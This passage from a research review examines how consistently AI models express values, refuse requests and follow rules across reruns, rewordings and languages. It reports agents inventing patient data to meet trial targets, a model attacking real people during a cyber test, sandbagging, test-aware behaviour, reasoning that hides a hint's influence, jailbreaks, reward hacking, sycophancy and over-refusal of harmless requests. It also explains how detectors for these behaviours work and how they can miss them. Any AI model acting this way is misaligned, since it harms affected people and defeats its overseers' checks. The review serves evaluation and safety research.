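| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
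| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning greatly reduced reversals in the three GPT-5.4 models, reduced them slightly in two others, and increased them in GLM-4.5. But in all six models, fewer curves had a clear upward trend when reasoning was on, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves passed but only 58.0% had a clear upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. A pass rate that counted only the curves that moved would give a fairer comparison.

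Size did not predict coherence either. GPT-5.4 Mini had fewer reversals than both the smaller Nano and the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed 60.0% of the time, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results are evidence that coherence does not simply grow with scale, but they come mostly from one model family, and flat curves can raise the score.

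The results by subject are weaker evidence still. Without reasoning, models passed on 38% of curves about personal freedom, 40% about religion and 68% about life and species. With reasoning, the figures were 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about freedom and religion in their training text. But the religion figures rest on a single ladder, and those for the other two subjects on three and four. One badly worded step on the religion ladder could cause reversals in every model, against many of the 30 comparison statements.

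Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separated noise from lasting contradictions more directly. They asked six models to judge what a described user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, so the study concerns judgments about someone else's preferences. If a user would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost the same, raising the first flight's price by $100 should make the two equally appealing. The researchers asked for the separate values and for the price change 15 times each and compared the averages.

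In 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than sampling noise could readily explain. But they clearly favored opposite options in only 2% to 13%. As in the ladder study, the models' answers mostly agreed about which option was better, even when they were inconsistent in other ways.

People contradict themselves too. Ford and colleagues cite research that found people rarely commit serious violations of transitivity once the analysis allows for noise in their answers. Without that allowance, people would look less coherent than they are. Ajayi and colleagues collected no answers from people, so nobody knows what pass rate a thoughtful person would get.

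### Survey questions and moral dilemmas

Researchers often use surveys to measure a model's values, but the format can change the results. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or had the models reply with only a number instead of an option's full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model's values resemble one country's and reach a different conclusion after reversing the scale.

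Models also compared cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values, such as individualism or collectivism. Their ratings changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions when they were asked to give reasons first. This is less clearly a fault than sensitivity to the order of a scale, because thinking about a choice can be a good reason to change it.

Paraphrasing didn't change most models' answers in the *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, so newer models may be more consistent. But Khan and colleagues changed the answer format instead of paraphrasing the questions, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

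*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values that models expressed in short and long answers. The researchers gave small models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should tell others about her health. In the short version, the model chose an action, and the researchers inferred its values from those each action served. Telling others might serve honesty and courage, while keeping quiet might serve privacy. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the value behind each argument, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

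The values inferred from the two versions were weakly correlated. Training the models as assistants modestly improved the match. The rankings inferred from long answers also changed with the number of arguments. They were less consistent on opinion questions about subjects such as crime and technology than on everyday dilemmas.

Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. Choosing what Emma should do is a different task from deciding which argument to put first, and GPT-4o may have mislabeled some arguments. Noise also limits how well two measures can agree. If each measure correlated at only 0.6 with a repeat of itself, the expected correlation between the two would be at most 0.6, even if both reflected the same values. The study is still good evidence that a tester shouldn't use small models' multiple-choice answers to predict what those models will emphasize in an essay.

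### Unstable, torn or sensitive to context

A model may give different answers about Emma because its values are unstable, because it is responding sensibly to different facts, or because it gives the arguments on both sides equal weight. A tester can separate these cases by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, then changing one that should. The table gives invented results for three models, as the percentage of runs in which each advises Emma to tell her colleagues.

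| | Swayed by wording | Torn | Sensitive to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Options in reverse order | 10% | 51% | 6% |
| Question reworded | 45% | 49% | 4% |
| Emma's illness is contagious | 50% | 85% | 97% |

Averaged over the first three versions, the first two models both advise telling in 50% of runs. But the first model's advice depends on the question's wording, while the second model's advice is evenly split in each version. The third model changes its advice only when Emma's colleagues are at risk, which is a good reason to change it. A test that required the same answer in all four versions would penalize the third model for responding to that risk.

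Being torn between two options is different from valuing them equally. If someone valued two jobs exactly equally, an extra $100 a year in one would settle the choice. Someone torn between careers in law and music might still be torn if the law job paid $100 more, even though they would prefer the law job with the raise to the same job without it. Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening. A torn model could therefore reverse its choices on a ladder by chance, because the small improvement at each step might not be enough to settle them.

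Existing studies rarely include enough versions of a question to tell these cases apart. In the *Hot Mess* study, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between answers to a question about being disconnected. It may have been torn between them, or small differences in its reasoning may have swayed it. Giving models a neutral option would help, as it did when GPT-4o compared countries, though a model might also choose that option just to avoid a sensitive subject. When the wording sways a model, averaging over many wordings gives a steadier figure, but that figure depends on which wordings the tester chose.

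## How steady refusals and other safety behaviour are

A questionnaire shows which option a model picks, but not what it will do when someone makes a real request. Testers therefore also count how often a model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how often it breaks the rules in a simulated job. The refusal rate for harmful requests means little on its own, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

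Each of these rates averages over both runs and requests, so it may not show the difference between models A and B from the first section.

### The same harmful request, twenty times

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or complied. The table shows the percentage of requests whose replies received more than one verdict.

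| | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The last column is higher partly because it covers four times as many runs. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, five runs have a 23% chance of including both a refusal and another response, and 20 runs have a 64% chance. These percentages are therefore comparable only between studies with the same number of runs.

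Most of the requests whose verdicts varied between runs still had a usual verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Over all 20 runs the match rate was 92.5%, so a tester who made each request once would get a verdict that differed from the majority on about one request in 13.

For a dangerous request, a single failure can matter more than how the model responds on most runs. Larsen found that the model fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. In about half of those 454, the model complied on at least half of its runs, so many were requests it regularly answers rather than cases where it rarely slips.

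Verdicts were least stable on requests for copyrighted text. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of these requests had fewer than 16 matching verdicts out of 20, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. Much of the instability therefore seems to reflect uncertainty about whether copying protected text is harmful.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six larger models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 7,664 prompts from public tests. When a model refused a prompt that wasn't clearly harmful, Jordan gave it the same prompt four more times. In at least 399 of about 4,500 cases (9%), the four new replies were a mix of refusals and non-refusals. The number of inconsistent cases may be higher, because this count omits prompts that a model refused at first and then answered all four times.

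### Format, language and the previous message

Formatting alone can trigger refusals of harmless requests. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) sent Claude Fable 5.1 the same forty digits in two formats. No requests were refused when the digits ran together, but 44% were refused when spaces separated them. The refusals contained no text and carried a cybersecurity label, which suggests that the decision depended on the prompt rather than on anything the model wrote.

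*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research prompts, found that in one experiment most refusals from Anthropic's models came from the company's content filter. A refusal rate measured this way describes the whole product and may reveal little about the model itself.

A request's grammatical form also affects how often it is refused. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the forms that drew the most refusals of harmful requests also drew the most refusals of harmless ones. Requests phrased as commands were refused 100% of the time when harmful and 25% of the time when harmless. For requests phrased as statements, the rates were 98% and 30%.

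How often a model refuses harmful requests can vary widely between languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested models on 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the English prompts and 34.6% of the Latvian ones. The 70-billion-parameter version was much steadier, at 3.3% in English and 5.6% in Latvian. The prompts were not exact translations of one another, which may account for some of the difference.

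The same researchers took versions of both models with their refusals disabled and taught them to refuse again. After training on English examples alone, the larger model gave harmful answers to 0.05% of English prompts but 19.8% of Slovenian ones. Training on all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian figure to 1.5%, though it used 12 times as many examples. The smaller model did about as well with English alone, so it is hard to predict when refusals will carry over to another language.

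Earlier messages in a conversation can also change whether a model refuses. Salespeople sometimes ask for too much, wait for a refusal, and then ask for what they wanted. Jordan tried this on nine models with 60 requests for a negative opinion, such as which institution of some type deserves a particular accusation. The larger request was to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. The table shows the percentage of the smaller requests that each of four models answered, with ten runs per request.

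| | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The tactic more than doubled Opus 5's compliance and almost eliminated Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Asking one harmless question first lowered compliance in all nine models. The requests were all of one type, and Jordan chose ones that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, so these effects may differ in size for other requests. But a test that starts a new conversation for every request can't detect such effects.

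### Variation in the judge

Most of these studies use a language model to judge whether a reply is a refusal, and the judge can be inconsistent too. If a model refuses a request on all 20 runs but the judge mislabels 2% of replies at random, there is a 33% chance that at least one label will be wrong and the model will appear inconsistent.

The cleanest way to measure the judge's inconsistency is to have it grade identical replies. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same reply to 154 of Larsen's requests on all five runs, but the judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of them. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical replies across all runs for 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed verdicts on only one. The judge ran at temperature 1, which probably made it less consistent.

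Different judges also classify some replies differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B agreed on 89.1% of the replies that both judged. When Larsen kept only the replies they agreed on, the share of requests with more than one verdict fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Only part of that drop reflects judge error, because judges disagree most about borderline replies, and a model that answers inconsistently will write more of those.

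The "partly complied" label also accounts for some of the variation. Across all four models, 24.9% of requests received more than one of the three verdicts. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, 11.4% of requests still received both refusal and compliance verdicts. When he counted it as compliance, 17.8% did.

These errors can partly cancel in an overall score. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated its tests at temperature 0 and found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed. Changes in opposite directions nearly balanced, though one summary score still moved by up to 0.06. Missing verdicts are harder to correct. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to grade a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another graded them all. If a judge is most likely to decline sensitive items, discarding the ungraded items will bias the score.

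### Misconduct when the details of a task change

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents break rules to meet a target. In one of their 40 scenarios, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. The model MiniMax M2.7 dismissed 25 ineligible patients' test results as data-entry errors and replaced them with invented results.

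Each scenario has one version that demands the result ("We must ensure...") and another that only describes the benefit of achieving it. Four language models judged the agents' conduct. The table shows results for five of the 12 agents tested.

| | Runs with misconduct | Scenarios: both versions | Scenarios: one version only | Scenarios: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 21 | 7 | 11 |
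| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 14 | 7 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 8 | 11 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 6 | 5 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Across all 12 agents, the verdict differed between the two versions in 80 of 473 pairs (17%). In 50 of those pairs, the agent misbehaved only when the instructions demanded the result, and in the other 30 only when they didn't. Judge error probably explains few of the differences, since at least three of the four judges agreed about misconduct in 96.5% of runs. But each agent ran each version only once, so some of the differences could be run-to-run variation. A tester would have to repeat both versions to find out.

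The largest contrast was between two scenarios in which an agent analyzes experimental data and checks whether it passes a statistical threshold. Agents misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Each scenario had at most 24 runs, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance variation between runs. Li and colleagues suggest that the institutional setting matters. However, the scenarios also differ in other details, and the researchers picked out this pair because the contrast was striking. To isolate the cause, they would need to change only the purpose of the report.

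The choice of scenarios can change a misconduct rate as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.5's rate of 21% helps compare it with other models on the same scenarios, but it isn't an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 misbehaves in actual use.

### Faults too rare to appear in a test

Claude Opus 4.7 may still misbehave occasionally, despite its clean record. The pass@k formula also gives the chance of seeing a fault at least once in n independent runs, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the fault's rate. A fault with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of appearing in 100 runs. A tester doing 100 runs would miss it about nine times out of ten, even though it would occur about a thousand times in a million uses.

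After n runs without a fault, the tester can calculate how high the fault rate might still be. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no faults. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault | 95% upper bound after no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.0% |
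| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 0.1% |

Opus 4.7 had 80 clean runs, so this rule would give an upper bound of just under 4%. Li and colleagues report a higher bound, 8.81%, for two reasons. They counted the two versions of each scenario as one observation, because an agent that behaves well in one is likely to behave well in the other. They also used a stricter standard, under which a clean result would have only a 2.5% chance if the true failure rate were at the bound.

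Repeating the same scenarios does not replace testing new ones. Suppose a model always misbehaves in one scenario out of 1,000 and never in the rest. A tester who picks 40 scenarios at random and runs each 75 times will do 3,000 runs but have only a 4% chance of including the one where the model misbehaves.

The bound also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that recent models often suspect they are in a test. Good conduct in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct in use. A test can also make a model look worse than it is in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

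It is unclear how much models change their behaviour when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found little effect in open reasoning models and another in which voiced suspicion raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. Testers also cannot rely on models to mention their suspicions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of tests when asked afterward but raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3%.

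### Whether models can predict their own conduct

A model that could predict its own refusals could warn users about requests on which its behavior is uncertain. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to state their confidence, then made the request in a new conversation. The study used 300 requests, each in three wordings.

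| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 95.7% | 93.0% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| ECE | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.216 |
| Correct when the model usually complied but sometimes refused | 77.8% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 55.6% |

Sonnet 4.5 was very well calibrated overall. It gave the highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. GPT-5.2 used its highest rating about as often, but 80% of its wrong predictions had that rating. Llama often predicted a refusal and then complied.

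The last row covers requests that a model refused in about a third of their wordings. Always predicting compliance would be right about two-thirds of the time on these requests. GPT-5.2's predictions were no more accurate than that, while those of the two Claude models were somewhat more accurate.

Gondil tested three wordings of each request, with one reply to each, so a request's refusal rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. It was therefore nearly inevitable that almost none would fall between 40% and 60%, which is Gondil's basis for concluding that truly ambiguous requests are rare. Larsen ran each request 20 times, which gives better evidence, and found some that a model refused half the time.

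Gondil cites earlier work by Binder and colleagues in which language models learned to predict their own behavior with well-calibrated confidence. But a model that can identify misbehavior may still misbehave. When Li and colleagues had each agent judge records of its own runs, the agents together condemned 247 of the 298 runs in which they had misbehaved (83%). Grok 4.20, which misbehaved most, condemned 46 of its 49. A model acting as judge is told to look for violations. It had no such instructions while doing the task, so it may not have identified the problem at the time.

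Testers who only ask a model about its principles can be misled about how it behaves. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

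### Consistency training

Developers can train a model to behave the same way when irrelevant details change. In the usual method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first replies to a plain request, such as a question or a request for help building a bomb. The developer then adds an irrelevant cue to the request, such as the user's opinion or a role-playing story meant to get around the model's refusals (a jailbreak). Finally, the developer trains the model to give its original reply to the altered request, so nobody has to write a correct answer.

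In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models. For jailbreaks, they trained only on requests that the model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, the share of jailbreaks that worked on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. BCT also reduced sycophancy without lowering MMLU scores.

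A drawback of BCT was that the model refused more harmless requests that look harmful. Irpan and colleagues also tried activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activity on the two prompts instead of its replies. Averaged over two test sets of each kind, Gemini complied with 5.7% of jailbreaks and answered 75.5% of harmless requests after BCT, compared with 38.1% and 88.3% after ACT. The researchers expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

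Training can also teach a model to hide a hint's influence on its answer. When a question contains a hint about the answer, a model sometimes mentions it in its reasoning, which helps anyone checking its work. BCT discourages this because it trains the model to reproduce a reply written without the hint. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that after BCT, two small open models mentioned the hints much less often in cases where the hints still changed their answers.

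Their alternative rewards the model only for matching rates. If p is the rate at which the model follows the hint and q is the rate at which it gives the same answer without the hint, each reply earns

reward = −(p − q)(T − p)

Here T is 1 if the reply follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. With p at 40% and q at 5%, a reply that follows the hint scores −0.21 and one that doesn't scores +0.14, whatever the reasoning mentions. On kinds of hints not used in training, this method reduced the hints' influence at least as much as BCT did, and the models still mentioned the hints. The method needs far more computation per question, because the researchers sampled 128 replies to each version to estimate the rates.

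All of these methods depend on the model behaving well when the cue is absent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, producing 108 faulty models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training in more than 600 runs. The faults were reward hacking (cheating to get a high score), emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice), sycophancy, and reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the misconduct rate after ACT and BCT, and how many of 20 runs improved.

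| | ACT: change | ACT: runs improved | BCT: change | BCT: runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 20 | −48.5 | 19 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 19 | −17.5 | 19 |
| Misleading patterns | +9.5 | 6 | −13.2 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 2 | +10.0 | 7 |

Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency removes faults that appear inconsistently and strengthens those that appear consistently. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while attempts at cheating varied widely. But some of the improvement came from retraining alone. When the researchers trained models on just one of their own replies to each prompt, without checking for consistency, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and sycophancy barely changed.

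These results are compatible with Irpan and colleagues' success in reducing sycophancy. Their models usually answered honestly when the user expressed no opinion, so consistency training extended that honesty to cases where the user did express one. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, often in the same replies they were trained to copy. Prior training as an assistant also made a difference. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged in the assistant versions.

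Consistency training also weakened refusals. On StrongREJECT, a test of responses to harmful requests, the average harmful compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting consistent faults such as sycophancy before this training, and repeating safety tests afterward.

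## What the pattern of right and wrong answers reveals

A refusal rate or an accuracy score doesn't show which questions a model refused or got right, so two models with the same score may have failed quite different questions. If a model fails questions that nearly every other model passes, and passes ones that most others fail, something other than its general ability is probably affecting the result. This pattern has at least five possible explanations.

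| Explanation | How it produces the odd pattern | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The model is lucky on hard questions and unlucky on easy ones | Whether its answers change on repeated runs |
| Uneven skills | The model is strong where most models are weak, and vice versa | Whether the failures share a subject |
| Faulty questions | The answer key rejects correct answers | Whether other strong models fail the same questions |
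| A changed model | The provider has altered or replaced the model behind the same name | Whether it still gives its earlier answers |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately misrepresents its ability or ordinary conduct during the test | Whether it behaves the same way outside the test |

These checks can rule out some explanations but rarely leave only one. For example, a model that sandbagged in only one subject would look like a model with uneven skills.

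### Item response theory

To call a pattern odd, a tester needs to know how likely each answer was. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for tests of people, estimates this from a table of many test-takers' answers to the same questions. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item discrimination, a, sets how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and is unrelated to confidence discrimination. When a is 2, a model one point above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a model one point below has a 12% chance. When a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answers are only weak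 evidence of which model is stronger.

Software finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the whole table. A question's difficulty therefore measures how hard it is for the models in the table, which may differ from how hard it is for people.

### Two models that score three out of five

Suppose a test has five questions with difficulties from −2 to 2, all with an item discrimination of 2. Model C gets the three easiest right, and model D gets the three hardest right. When every question has the same item discrimination, the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers, so both models have an estimated ability of about 0.5.

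| Difficulty | Chance of a right answer at ability 0.5 | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.3% | right | wrong |
| −1 | 95.3% | right | wrong |
| 0 | 73.1% | right | right |
| 1 | 26.9% | wrong | right |
| 2 | 4.7% | wrong | right |

Multiplying the chances of the five results gives the probability of the whole pattern, which is about 48% for model C and 3 in a million for model D.

Person fit is a measure of how plausible a pattern is, given the test-taker's estimated ability. A common version, l_z, starts from the logarithm of the pattern's probability:

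l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tester then compares l with the mean E and variance V that it would have for a test-taker of the same ability:

E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

V = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

l_z = (l − E) / √V

In the example, E is −1.59 and V is 1.37. Model C's l is −0.73, which gives an l_z of 0.73. Model D's l is −12.73, which gives an l_z of −9.5, so its pattern of right and wrong answers is extremely improbable.

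Five questions are too few for finer judgments. If model C had missed the middle question and got the next hardest one right instead, its l_z would be −0.98, though few people would find that pattern suspicious.

### What eight safety tests measure

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to alignment questions. They collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. A "right" answer is any response scored as correct on the benchmark, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one, or telling the truth, so "ability" means a tendency to respond in that way.

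The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many correlated scores. Across the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

A single safety average can mislead when its tests differ in whether they reward strict refusal. Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also tended to do well on a similar test called SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. But they tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging the three scores therefore partly cancels out differences in how strictly models refuse. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness,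 with a correlation of 0.01.

The finding that there are three factors is less certain than that there is more than one. Some statistical criteria favored two, and the researchers treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

IRT also helps to shorten a test. A question is most informative when its item discrimination is high and the model has about an even chance of answering it correctly. The researchers chose each question based on the model's answers so far. On three of the benchmarks, score estimates from about ten questions chosen this way had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. The advantage faded as tests grew longer. At 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

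### Detecting prompted sandbagging

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then tested whether person fit could detect a model that behaves unusually well during a test. They prompted models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated, then gave them 196 requests from HarmBench. In uniform sandbagging, the instruction covered every request. There were also two selective kinds. In targeted sandbagging, the instruction covered only the category of harm where the model was weakest, and in triggered sandbagging, it covered only requests containing a certain phrase.

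The researchers flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or less, because 10% of 171 models without these instructions fell below that cutoff. If l_z had followed a standard normal distribution, a 10% false-alarm rate would have required a cutoff of −1.28, so setting the cutoff from real models was sensible.

| Kind of sandbagging | Runs that person fit flagged |
|---|---|
| Targeted | 28 of 31 (90%) |
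| Triggered | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Uniform | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person fit misses most uniform sandbagging because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a stricter character. Its estimated ability still changes by a median of 1.69 points, so the researchers added a second check that compares the model's ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate. This check flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

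The second check works only if the tester has a trustworthy earlier record. If a model had been equally overcautious in every test since its release, the check would find no change. Using both checks also gives an honest model two chances to be flagged, so the combined false-alarm rate must be at least 10%.

A 10% false-positive rate matters a great deal if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models sandbag selectively and a person-fit test flags nine of them. It will also flag about 99 of the 990 honest models, so only one in 12 flagged models will be a sandbagger. A low l_z is a reason to investigate a model, but it can't show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

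The most important limit is that the models were following a simple instruction to sandbag. The researchers warn that a model trained to sandbag, or one scheming on its own, might be harder to catch. The detection rates are therefore evidence that person fit works on crude sandbagging, but they don't show how often it would catch a model trying to avoid detection.

### A different model behind the same name

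The same researchers used models' individual answers to check whether a provider was still serving the same model. This requires knowing how often an unchanged model's results differ between runs. On Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusals, the score changed on a median of 2.8% of questions when the researchers repeated the test. On TruthfulQA, where the automatic judge was more sensitive to small differences, the median was 25%.

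One study asked 16 hosted models 500 questions each and matched their answers to answers on record. The method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It did not separate two listings that agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with itself, which suggests that both names led to the same model.

One hosted model's results changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions in two months, when the researchers expected only 2.0% to change from ordinary variation. The comparison can't show whether the provider replaced the model or changed the software that runs it. Either way, the old test scores no longer described what users were getting.

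### When the question is at fault

In the examples so far, we have assumed that the answer key is correct. If it is wrong, a strong model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. We can also detect this from the table of answers, because stronger models will match the key less often than weaker ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this reversal to search seven benchmarks for errors. They used a four-parameter version of IRT:

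P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The added parameters are a floor c, which allows for lucky guesses, and a ceiling d, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. For each question, the researchers fitted one curve with the ceiling fixed at 1 and another with it fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, the chance of matching the key falls as ability rises, and the question is worth rechecking.

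The method, applied to 114 models and about 19,000 questions, flagged 874 of the questions. GPT-5.4 reviewed the answer keys and classified 81% of the flagged questions as either mislabeled or lacking a single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong key. In one flagged question about business etiquette in Japan, the preferred answer stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

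Errors were much more common in some benchmarks than others. The method flagged fewer than 1% of questions in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, but 32% in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, which tests how well models judge other models' answers. Many errors came from mechanical rules for deciding which answer was better, and others from uncorrected mistakes in older benchmarks.

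One weakness of the audit is that GPT-5.4 may share other strong models' mistakes. If they all give the same plausible wrong answer, the method will flag a good question. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using it to choose questions for people to review, not to change the answer keys automatically.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also help identify models whose scores are suspect. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model built to score other models' answers, agreed with the key on 78% of the flagged preference questions, compared with 38% for similar models. Ability can't easily explain agreement with wrong answers. The model may have seen the benchmark's answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but Land and Bikel couldn't tell which.

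### The faulty airline tasks in τ-bench

Tests of agents can go wrong in more ways, because the instructions, the simulated customer, the database and the answer key must all be consistent. In one τ-bench airline task, the policy allows an agent to compensate a customer for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation. The customer wants neither, but the answer key requires a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

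In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed the benchmark and found so many problems that they estimated no agent could score much above 70% on the airline tasks. They corrected the answer keys and added missing details to the customers' instructions, which changed the ranking of the three models they tested.

| | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
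| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |

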